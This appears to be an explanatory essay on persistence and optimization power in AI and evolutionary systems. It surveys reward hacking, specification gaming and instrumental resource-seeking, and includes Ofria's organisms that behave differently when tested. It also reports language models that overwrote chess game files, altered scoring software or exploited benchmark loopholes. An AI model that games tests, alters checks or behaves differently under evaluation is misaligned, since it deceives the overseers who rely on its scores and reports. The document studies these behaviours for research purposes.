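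Flint's account also gives a system no credit for coming close, because a state is either in the target set or outside it. The size of the basin doesn't show how long a system takes to return, or how long it would continue before giving up. Flint suggests adding a time limit to the definition, mainly because every system runs down eventually. With a limit of a day, a robot that always quits after an hour would have a smaller basin than an otherwise identical robot that keeps going, because the robot that quits would never reach the target from places more than an hour away. Robustness, like Yudkowsky's bits, therefore depends partly on persistence.

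### A worked example with blocked routes

Suppose that a system is trying to reach a destination and that each route has an 80% chance of being impassable, independently of the others. The system finds and tries *k* different routes. It fails only if all of them are impassable, so its chance of getting through is:

P(success) = 1 − 0.8ᵏ

If each route has an independent 20% chance of working, a system that can try 5 routes has a 67% chance that at least one will work. With 10 routes the chance is 89%, and with 20 it is 99%. A system that will probably fail on its first attempt therefore becomes very hard to stop if it can try many routes, even though each attempt is no more likely to work than the first.

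These figures stay the same if the destination changes from a hospital to a casino, provided there are as many routes and the same chance of finding each one impassable. They also stay the same whether the traveller chose the destination, was assigned it by an employer, or will die if they don't reach it. This doesn't prove that real systems behave this way, because the formula leaves out the origin of the goal. But someone who thinks the origin matters would have to claim that it changes either the number of routes the system tries or the chance that each one works.

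The number of routes a system tries, *k*, is the number it can find or the number it is willing to try, whichever is smaller. A traveller who knows 20 routes but goes home after the fifth failure has a 67% chance of arriving. So does one who would try 20 but can think of only 5. Someone who saw only how often the two arrived could not tell them apart, though a better map would help only the second. Continuing after the fifth failure raises *k* by the same amount whether a traveller continues because they care about the destination or a program continues because nobody wrote a rule telling it to stop.

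In an exchange on the forum page of the AI researcher Jeremy Gillen, one participant made a related distinction between two kinds of system. The first pursues a single fixed goal in every context. The second can work capably toward goals, but which goal it pursues, if any, depends on the context. The participant thought that high capability implies only the second kind. Such a system might be able to find 20 routes to almost anywhere and still, in a given context, not set out. Another participant replied that this flexibility is unstable, because an agent that is easily distracted does worse at everything else and so has a reason to correct the habit. That may be true of some agents, but their ability to find routes doesn't imply that they will change in this way.

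Extra options help less when their failures aren't independent. If there is a 10% chance that a flood has closed every road in the valley, the chance of arriving by road can't exceed 90%, however many roads the traveller tries. Retrying the same road is an extreme case, since the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first unless something has changed. A good search therefore also finds options that fail for different reasons, such as a boat, which would be useless on most days but would work in a flood.

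Each additional route also raises the chance of success by less than the one before. The second raises it by 16 percentage points, and the twenty-first by about a quarter of a point. A traveller who uses fuel and time on each attempt will usually have good reason to stop long before then, but a system that doesn't count the fuel and time it uses lacks that reason to stop.

### Why an imposed goal requires the same means

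Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, gives a reason to doubt that an imposed goal must influence behaviour less strongly than a natural one. Anyone who holds that machines have only derived purposes can accept all of this arithmetic and still suspect that it must. Fourie's argument uses Aristotle, who first drew a sharp line between natural things and artifacts.

Aristotle held that a natural thing has a source of change and rest within itself. An oak grows, feeds itself and reproduces because of what it is. A bed has no such source of its own. If it burns, it does so because it is wood rather than because it is a bed. Fourie groups AI systems with the bed, since their goals come from outside, through design, training and use. He agrees with the enactivists and Boudry on this point.

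But Aristotle also described hypothetical necessity, which is what must be true for a certain end to come about. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams, suitably arranged. A bed has to be stable and roughly level, though nothing in the nature of wood requires this. The same reasoning applies when nature fixes the end. A bird's nest has to hold the weight of the eggs, just as a bed has to hold the weight of the sleeper. The fact that a carpenter chose the bed's purpose doesn't reduce how strong its joints must be.

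Fourie applies this to instrumental goals, which a system pursues only because they help with something else. If a company trains a system to plan far ahead and then uses it where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary for the task even though nobody asked for it. Fourie concludes that developers can't remove such goals the way they would remove a software bug and can only manage them, for example by limiting what the system can do or how far ahead it plans. He allows that behaviour can also arise by coincidence, when a user's request happens to combine with the training and the surroundings in a way nobody foresaw.

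Fourie's argument removes a supposed weakness of imposed goals, but it doesn't show that a system will do what its goal requires. Hypothetical necessity concerns what has to happen if an end is to be achieved, and a system may fail to achieve it. A house can't fetch the bricks it needs, for example. To conclude that a system will look for fuel because its end requires more, we must also assume that it has a model that predicts how fuel would help, a search that finds the option of getting some, and enough persistence to carry out the plan.

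"Necessary" is also often too strong a word, because most goals can be reached in several ways. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a weaker but more exact claim about their ideal agent. In their model, extra resources can only add to the agent's feasible strategies, so having them never makes its best option worse. Suppose the agent is indifferent to some region of the world, meaning that nothing that happens there affects *U* directly. If it can gather enough resources there to replace those it uses in the process, as solar panels eventually return the energy that went into making them, doing so will never lower its score, and will raise it if the resources make a better strategy possible elsewhere. The proof holds for any *U* of the kind they allow, regardless of where *U* came from.

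In the example of the blocked routes, resources raise *k* because a traveller with money can hire the boat. This is why a system with a narrow goal may do things that seem unrelated to that goal, but only if it can take those actions and predict their results.

### The dispute over chess engines

The argument about whether chess engines have goals depends on which actions a system can take. *The Problem* is an introduction to the dangers of AI from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. It uses the chess program Stockfish to show that software can behave in a goal-oriented way without human-like desires. According to MIRI, Stockfish "relentlessly pursues" winning. It never goes easy on an opponent out of fairness or mercy, and if someone obstructs its plan, it changes the plan at once.

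MIRI describes both parts of tenacity here, persistence in the refusal to go easy and reach in the change of plan. Elsewhere in the same document, it lists them separately when it argues that long tasks require both skill at adapting to obstacles and a disposition to continue.

*Chess bots do not have goals* responds to this passage. The critic observes that a chess program ignores an opponent's illegal moves, doesn't look for more games so that it can win more often, and doesn't try to unsettle a human opponent or bait a weak one into mistakes. It also gets no reward for winning once its training is over. The critic accepts that the program optimizes something like winning among valid chess moves, but says "trying to win" is a poor description of what it does anywhere else.

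The critic's explanation is that training does not favour the objective of winning by any means. Programs built to win by any means, to win by legal moves, or only to pick the move with the highest calculated value would all make the same moves on a chessboard. They would behave differently only in situations beyond the board, which the training never includes. If anything, the training works against winning by any means, since any part of the network that dealt with the outside world would take up capacity that could have gone into better chess.

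A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* replied in the comments that chess systems are safe because they have a very small range of actions, not because they aren't pursuing goals. Their possible outputs are so few that a person could list them all in advance and check that none would do harm. The employee added that the chess example was a response to two common objections, that AI will never be better than people at cognitive tasks and that it will never pursue goals robustly over long periods. As far as the employee knew, nobody at MIRI believed that enough optimization would make a chess program dangerous.

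The critic still objected, arguing that the relevant factor is how narrow the training is, not how many outputs the system has. A language model that learned to play excellent chess could write any sentence, but its training would not give it the goal of winning outside the game.

The two explanations are compatible, because a planning system will use an action only if it can perform the action and its model can predict the result. Suppose an engineer connects Stockfish to a robot arm that could knock over the opponent's clock. Stockfish's play would not change, because its model contains squares and pieces but no physical clocks. A program with a complete model of chess clocks would also leave the clock alone if it could only output legal moves. The MIRI employee is right that a narrow range of actions is enough to keep the engine harmless, and the critic is right that widening the range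 would not by itself lead it to do anything new.

Fortune (2025) reported on an experiment in which language models played chess with access to the computer running the game and sometimes used means other than legal moves. The models had more actions available to them than the chess engine Stockfish does, but they had also learned about far more than chess, so the experiment doesn't show which difference explains their behavior.

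Which obstacles a system can get past always depends on the actions available to it. Stockfish can get past almost any defence on the chessboard, but it can't respond to a power cut because it can only choose chess moves. The same is true of people, and of systems whose goals weren't imposed. A prisoner in solitary confinement has the same mind and wishes as before the arrest, and just as much to lose, but can get round far fewer obstacles. It therefore makes little sense to call one system more tenacious than another without saying what each can do.

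It also means that strong optimization can be quite safe in the right place. *Domain-limited optimization* compares it to electricity, which people use in enormous quantities because they know how to keep it inside the wires. Fourie's proposal to limit what AI systems can do rests on a similar hope. Such a limit doesn't make a chess engine less useful, since people only want chess moves from it. But a system that writes and runs programs is useful because it can do so many things, and the MIRI employee doubts that anyone could check every possible output in advance. Its designers may leave it actions they don't know about, and if one of those scores well, a good enough search will eventually find it.

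## Evolutionary algorithms that exploit loopholes

An evolutionary algorithm produces candidates partly at random, tries them out and copies the ones that score best. It makes no predictions, unlike a navigation device, which uses its map to predict where a route leads before the driver sets off.

Suppose an engineer wants a program that makes a simulated robot walk. She writes a fitness function, a rule that scores each program by how far its robot gets before falling. The computer generates a few hundred programs with random settings, and nearly all of their robots fall immediately. The computer deletes the lowest-scoring programs and copies the others with small random changes. Then it scores the copies and repeats the process, often for thousands of generations.

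Nothing in this loop wants the robot to walk or loses anything if it doesn't. The changes are blind, in that a change is no more likely to occur because it would help the robot walk. The computer stores a list of candidates and their scores, but no plan for improving them. The search still does better than guessing from scratch because every generation starts from the best results of the one before.

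### Falling creatures and crashed opponents

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary algorithms that surprised the people running them. Many involve a loophole, a way to score well on the stated objective without doing what its designer intended.

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. He hoped they would evolve limbs or move like snakes, and he scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The algorithm produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Falling moved them quickly, and some also somersaulted, which carried them further. Sims had to give each creature time to settle before the scoring began.

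Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and found a second loophole after closing the first. He initially scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. He then scored creatures by how far their lowest block rose from the ground. Some now scored almost ten times better. These had a heavy "head" on top of a long pole, and they kicked off and toppled head first, so that the foot of the pole swung high into the air.

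In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's AI class at the University of Texas held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. Most submitted programs that searched ahead, but one entry was an evolved neural network. Its move format let it choose squares extremely far away, and networks that did so right away won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

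The network had no model of its opponents' memory. Unlike a planning system, an evolutionary algorithm can select an action even if nothing in the system represents that action's effects. The action only has to be available and raise the score. Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit that depended on physical effects nobody had modelled.

The same process can also get past an obstacle without using a loophole. David Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target, and noticed that evolution was taking five times as long as before. A bug had disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm couldn't turn toward distant targets. The evolved networks moved the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot. They repeated this until the arm reached the target, as the researchers had intended. People dispute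 whether exploiting a loophole also counts as pursuing a goal, but the algorithm selects both kinds of solution in the same way.

### Ofria's attempts to stop adaptation

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, put three obstacles in front of a population evolving in Avida, and the population got past two of them. Avida is a program whose "digital organisms" are short lists of instructions that copy themselves, with occasional errors. The copies compete for limited space, so organisms that replicate faster tend to take over. Avida also supplies numbers, and organisms that perform certain calculations on these numbers run faster and so replicate faster.

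Ofria wanted to know how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Improvements in replication speed would confuse the results, so he tried to prevent them. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated. The system killed any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and returned the others to the population.

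Replication rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that he was supplying the same numbers in every test. The population had filled with organisms that, as he told Discover (2005), were playing dead. They stopped replicating when they received those numbers and replicated quickly when they received others.

Blind variation and selection are enough to explain what happened, although that description suggests the organisms knew about the danger. Suppose a random mutation makes an organism stop when it receives the test numbers. The mutant is slower than its parent during the test, so the system lets it live. If one of its descendants then gets a mutation that speeds up replication, the test can't detect the improvement because the descendant also stops during the test. Back in the population, it replicates faster than its neighbours. With an advantage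 of 10% per generation, its descendants would multiply about 117 times as much as the others over 50 generations. Ofria's test also killed the mutants whose improvements it could measure, which left more space for the ones that stopped during the test.

Ofria next drew the test numbers at random from the same range used in the ordinary environment, so the organisms could no longer tell when they were being tested. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise because organisms now evolved to perform the rewarded calculations only some of the time.

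Suppose a mutant performs a calculation with probability *q*, and the test catches it only if it performs the calculation there. The chance that it survives the test and then performs the calculation on a given occasion in the population is:

P(survives and benefits) = (1 − *q*) × *q*

A mutant that always performs the calculation never survives the test, and one that never performs it gains nothing. The best value of *q* is one half, which gives a mutant a 25% chance of surviving the test and then gaining from the calculation. The system tested only mutants, so exact copies of a survivor did not have to pass the test again.

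Ofria told Discover that he couldn't get the organisms to stop adapting, but Lehman and colleagues report that his third attempt worked. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms could no longer replicate slowly during the measurement and quickly the rest of the time, because he was now measuring the replication he wanted to limit. The population did not evolve a way around this, although the organisms were still mutating and competing.

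Someone who thinks that tenacity requires a stake could reply that these organisms had one, since a line that stops replicating will die out and nobody wrote a fitness function for them as Sims did for his creatures. Robert Pennock, a philosopher on the Avida team, told Discover that digital organisms were close to meeting biologists' criteria for life, except perhaps metabolism. Most enactivists think that without a metabolism the organisms have no stake. They don't produce or maintain the computer they run on, and Ofria's system could pause them without harming them. But Krcah's creatures had no stake even if these organisms did. The creatures didn't copy themselves, and their entire objective came from a formula that Krcah wrote, yet selection among them also produced a way around his correction.

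### How often loopholes turn up

These stories don't show how often evolutionary algorithms get round obstacles, because nobody knows how many failures or successes went unrecorded. Lehman and colleagues appealed for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists and chose their "greatest hits" from 90 submissions. Researchers whose populations stayed stuck had nothing surprising to send in. The collection also leaves out many loopholes, since researchers usually fix the problem and publish only the final, successful experiment.

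GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code, and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. In one case from the collection, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which is never out of order. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the repairs reported for GenProg and two similar systems. The overwhelming majority were wrong and amounted to deleting part of the program. When the researchers corrected the test scripts, added stronger tests and ran GenProg again, it repaired only 2 of 105 defects.

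Loopholes were therefore typical of GenProg's results. But the rerun also shows that the search could do little once people had closed them. For most of the 105 defects, GenProg found neither another loophole nor a real repair, although Lehman and colleagues say that better tests eventually led to properly repaired programs in the cases they describe.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, counted loopholes in a newer kind of evolutionary search where a language model writes the new candidates. The variation is no longer blind, but the computer still scores candidates and keeps the best. On a task of scheduling 300 database transactions, one winning program scored about five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. How often loopholes appear depends heavily on the scoring. Programs that skipped most of the work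 won 3 of 120 runs on the scheduling task and 22 of 120 on a task about serving requests to a language model, but none on two geometry tasks where the scoring program checked that the output was valid.

Selection also spreads a loophole once it appears. In the worst of the scheduling runs, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same loophole. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a safeguard in which a separate AI agent inspects every program that passes evaluation and bars those it suspects of cheating from becoming parents.

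*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that also evolves programs written by language models. The paper describes loopholes as a frequent failure but doesn't give a rate. One candidate program defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. An AI critic in the system looked for known loopholes before each experiment, but new ones still commonly emerged during the runs.

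### Why scoring progress can trap a search

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested whether rewarding candidates for getting closer to a goal helps a search reach it. The experiments evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. One version of the algorithm scored each robot by how close it was to the goal when time ran out. A second, called novelty search, ignored the goal and scored each robot by how far it finished from where other robots had finished. A third assigned scores at random. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

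| Maze | Scored by closeness to the goal | Scored by novelty | Scored at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal. A robot that drives into one gets a high score, but to reach the goal it would have to take a long detour through places much further from it. A mutant that covers only the first part of this detour finishes further from the goal than its parent did, so its score falls. Selection tends to remove it before its descendants can get further along the route, so the population collects in the dead end.

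Researchers call such an objective deceptive. Lehman and Stanley compare it to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. The person escapes by pushing their fingers further in, which looks like the opposite of progress.

Novelty search avoids this trap because a robot that finishes in the dead end scores poorly once many others have finished there. A robot that stops in a corridor where no other has stopped scores well, even if the corridor leads away from the goal, and its descendants build on its behavior. Eventually one of them finishes at the goal. The score didn't show whether a robot had solved the maze, so the experimenters had to check for that separately.

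The maze's walls also helped novelty search by limiting the number of new places where a robot could finish. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could keep scoring well by wandering in new directions outside the maze. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for scoring robots by closeness to the goal.

In 37 of the 40 runs on the hard maze, the search for the goal failed after using its full allowance of 250,000 robots. The search was persistent but not capable enough, and rewarding closeness to the goal more strongly would probably have kept the population in the dead end. Selecting hard for an objective therefore doesn't guarantee much optimization power. A navigation device with a map of the maze wouldn't have this problem, because it can compare complete routes, including those that first lead away from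 the destination.

But rewards for partial progress are sometimes essential. *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study the evolution of "equals", an operation that compares two binary numbers digit by digit. The shortest program for it that Ofria could write has 19 lines, and *Discover* magazine puts the odds of random mutation alone producing it at about one in a thousand trillion trillion, or roughly 90 bits. It reports that organisms evolved the operation in 23 of 50 runs when the researchers also rewarded simpler operations, and never when they didn't.

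Those simpler operations were steps toward "equals", unlike the dead ends in the maze. Even so, some ancestors of the successful organisms had mutations that slowed their replication, in two cases by half. When Ofria repeated the experiment with a limited supply of numbers, so that several kinds of organism could coexist, every run produced "equals", in about a fifth of the time. He suspects that having more species gave evolution more chances to succeed.

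### Whether a population can be tenacious

A fair objection is that no individual in these experiments overcame anything. Each of Sims's creatures had a fixed design for its ten-second trial, and didn't try walking before it fell. When Ofria's test caught an organism, the system killed it, so it didn't try a new approach. Only the population adapted, and it is odd to call a population stubborn when most of its members fail once and disappear.

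This is largely right about the evolved individuals. A creature that scores by falling has no other method once Sims gives it time to settle. The network that controlled the damaged robot arm did somewhat better, since it repeated its swing until the arm reached the target. But selection had produced the swing over many generations, and the network might not have been able to adapt if a different motor had failed.

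Ofria, though, was trying to stop replication rates from rising across the population, and killing individual organisms did not achieve that. Doctors face a similar problem with antibiotics. No bacterium works out how to defeat a drug, and the drug may kill nearly all of them, but the infection can come back if a few resistant ones survive and multiply. In both cases, the system to be stopped is the whole population together with the process that copies and selects its members. That system can be good at getting around countermeasures even though its members have very little ability to do so, and it needs neither foresight nor concern about the outcome.

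These cases don't show that an evolved program will be tenacious after the process ends. A winner taken out of the population keeps whatever abilities selection gave it, but not the population's ability to produce alternatives. The process itself was also easy to stop, since the experimenters decided how many generations to run and could switch off the computer at any time. No mutation in Avida could have prevented that, because the organisms' instructions affected only what happened inside the program.

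## Learning agents and language models that exploit loopholes

Each of Sims's creatures had only one way to move, so it could not adapt once falling over stopped earning points. A learning agent can adapt because it changes its behaviour with experience. If tenacity comes from optimization power, more capable learners should also find more of the loopholes in their objectives. Experiments mostly support this prediction, but some of the most capable language models of 2026 use very few of the loopholes available to them.

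### The boat race

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. A training algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions that earned more reward more likely. Over many rounds this produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The designer specifies how the reward is calculated but doesn't write the policy, and the reward is the only information the algorithm has about what the designer wanted.

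The classic example is an agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing, then circled there and timed its turns to hit them as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it didn't finish the race, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

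This agent had no knowledge of racing, whereas a current language model could explain what the agent was doing wrong. Circling took some skill, since a less skilled agent would have mistimed its turns and missed the targets. But OpenAI described only one agent, so this example doesn't show whether a weaker one would have done the same.

### Abler agents on flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) compared weaker and stronger agents trained on the same flawed rewards. In a traffic simulator, the agent drove a few cars among others that imitated human drivers, on a road with a merge or a bottleneck. In an epidemic simulator that used data from Austin, Texas, the agent tightened or loosened social distancing rules each day. Other agents gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

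For each setting, the researchers wrote a true reward that captured what a designer would want, then trained the agents on a flawed substitute. Most of the nine substitutes gave the right concerns the wrong weights or measured the wrong thing, and one covered only part of the road.

| Setting | Flaw in the reward | Did the true reward fall as agents got abler? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
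| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
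| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The researchers varied the agents' ability mainly by enlarging their neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks tended to score higher on the flawed reward, but in five of the nine cases they scored lower on the true reward. In four of these five, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size because the agent had switched to a different strategy.

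The clearest example is a task in which cars merge onto a highway. The designer wanted short commutes, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp and never merged. If 19 cars drive at 60 miles per hour and one stands still, the average is 57, so this earns more reward than all 20 cars driving at 50, even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

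Pan and colleagues also varied ability in three other ways, each in a single setting. In Riverraid, they trained an agent for longer on the reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose and then fell, even though they had classed the flawed reward as harmless. They gave the agent finer control of acceleration in the traffic simulator and more test results in the epidemic simulator. In both simulators, the added ability lowered the true reward and left the flawed reward, which the agents were trained on, about the same.

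Greater ability did no harm when the flawed reward and the true one favoured the same skills. In Riverraid, the flawed reward penalised shooting, so agents did best by surviving as long as possible while firing as little as possible. The true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks steered better, so they survived longer and collected more points from checkpoints. Some agents still found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could destroy it.

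Two of the five failures are debatable. In the epidemic, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public might resent restrictions when few people are visibly ill. In the diabetes case, the larger network lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin than a poorer patient might want to pay for. Some doctors and health officials would call both results improvements. The three traffic cases are more convincing because few designers would want a car that never leaves the ramp.

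A designer who tested these rewards beforehand might not have foreseen the problem, because in most cases the flawed reward and the true one were strongly correlated, even in fully trained agents. The problem came from unusual strategies that only the more capable agents found. This supports the claim about reach. Pan and colleagues use "optimization power" in a similar sense, to mean the range of policies that an agent can effectively search.

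### Selecting against an imperfect judge

No simple formula can score how helpful an answer is, so companies that train language models ask people which of two answers they prefer. The companies then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these preferences, and use its scores as the reward. The reward model makes mistakes, and a search for high scores will tend to find those mistakes.

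Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much damage this does. Human judgments are expensive, so a large reward model stood in for the people, and its scores counted as the true reward. The researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate it. In the simplest version of the experiment, called best-of-*n*, a language model wrote *n* answers to a question and a small reward model picked the one it scored highest. The true reward of the chosen answers followed this formula:

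true reward = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, a measure of how different the chosen answers are from the ones the language model would normally give. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the small reward model's errors pull it down later. Their values depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, chosen here only for illustration, the formula gives these results:

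| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance from the starting model (*d*) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.40 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The true reward peaks when the answer is chosen from about 43. Beyond about 180,000, it falls below zero, so the chosen answer is worse on average than the first one the model wrote. The highest-scoring answer out of ten is usually good, but out of 60,000 it is more likely to be one that the small reward model badly overrates. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that model's training examples, it may give high scores to answers that are far too long.

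Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers and then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 adds about 6 bits of optimization power on the small reward model's score, but the true reward in the table falls from 0.66 to 0.16.

But the language model wrote its answers the same way throughout, and only the number of tries grew. Replacing it with a model five times larger barely changed the gap between the two rewards, and the true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. This comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that in this setting the amount of selection matters more than the ability of the model producing the candidates. The reward model's ability mattered too, since larger reward models had smaller values of β and were harder to exploit.

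Reinforcement learning against the same reward models also made the true reward rise and then fall, along a slightly different curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted that curve to methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Here the smaller, less capable language models were more prone to one common error, relying heavily on simple features such as length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data.

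### Language models that cheat on tests

Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had language models play chess with access to the computer running the game. It told them to win against Stockfish, a chess engine that hardly any player can beat honestly. Morris reported in *Sore loser* (2025) that some models got Stockfish to choose their moves or overwrote the files that recorded the game. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 did this on their own initiative, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only after prompting. o1-preview and R1 are reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. They were better at many tasks than the other two models but had also been trained differently, so the comparison can't separate the effects of ability and training.

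METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, found similar behaviour in its own tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on OpenAI's o3, another reasoning model. Some of the programs o3 wrote found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed, and others altered the scoring software. METR had the impression that o3 did this much more than earlier models, but it hadn't measured the difference.

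How often o3 exploited loopholes depended heavily on the test. On HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, it did so in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often, and on one of those tasks it eventually did so in every run. Both tests used the same model, so ability can't explain the difference. METR suggests that o3 found more loopholes in RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, though the tasks may also have been harder. These figures are probably too low, because METR used two methods to find suspicious runs and each missed cases that the other caught.

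Unlike the boat agent, o3 had enough information to recognize that it was exploiting a loophole. METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans matched what the user intended, and it answered no every time. The model received no reward for its scores on METR's tests. METR thinks it exploited loopholes there anyway because training had rewarded similar tricks.

Human testers mostly didn't exploit the tasks in this way, even though METR paid them more for higher scores, and METR knew of only one case. Many testers could presumably have found some of the same loopholes, so ability alone doesn't make someone use them. However, testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did so. METR acknowledges that they might have behaved more like the models if they hadn't had these options.

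### Finding a loophole and using it

A system has to find a loophole and then use it. This gives a simple formula for how often we should see one exploited:

P(exploits) = P(finds) × P(uses it once found)

Suppose a strong model finds loopholes in 90% of tasks but uses only 2% of those it finds, while a weaker model finds them in 20% of tasks and uses half. The strong model will exploit 1.8% of tasks and the weaker one 10%, even though the strong model could exploit far more. Measured rates therefore give only a rough idea of what a model is able to exploit. Several studies in 2026 compared models with different abilities, and their results are easier to understand if we separate what a model exploits from what it could exploit.

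*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason, using eight settings that each contained a loophole. In one, a customer service assistant could raise its ratings by sending the feedback link only to friendly customers. In another, the file the model had to summarize was empty, and the model could pass the check by inventing a summary. The training raised the exploitation rate in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%.

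Part of this increase came from greater ability, because some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the training had used coding problems, so the models may have learned particular tricks rather than a general skill at finding loopholes.

In the same study, all six models exploited loopholes more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced exploitation, and the two Claude models had their highest rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning. More reasoning gives a model more chances both to find a loophole and to notice that the user wouldn't want it to use one.

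Models with similar success rates can differ widely in how often they exploit loopholes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 88.5% of tasks and o3 in 87.9%, but their exploitation rates were 0% and 11.8%. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploitation works out at only about 0.26. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, had the highest exploitation rate, 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model with different later training, had a rate of 0.6% and was only slightly less successful.

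In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found much the same in text-based games. They hid loopholes in the files around each game, such as a copy of the solution, so that software could detect when a model used one. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-Codex each won about 52% of the games they played honestly, but GPT-5.4 exploited a loophole in 8.5% of runs and GPT-5-Codex in 23.3%. Across the 12 models tested, the correlation between honest wins and exploitation is about 0.33, and it nearly disappears without the weakest model.

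Model size had little effect in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), where agents built statistical models from data that contained a misleading shortcut. The shortcut raised the score on a public test but didn't work on new data. Claude Opus 4.6 used it in 76% of runs and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 69%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it in 62% and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash in 65%. Both differences are within the margin of error. Opus 4.6 used the shortcut most often of the seven agents. Its predecessor had exploited no loopholes on Thaman's standard tasks, so a low rate on one test is little guarantee of a low rate on another.

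### Recent models that exploit less

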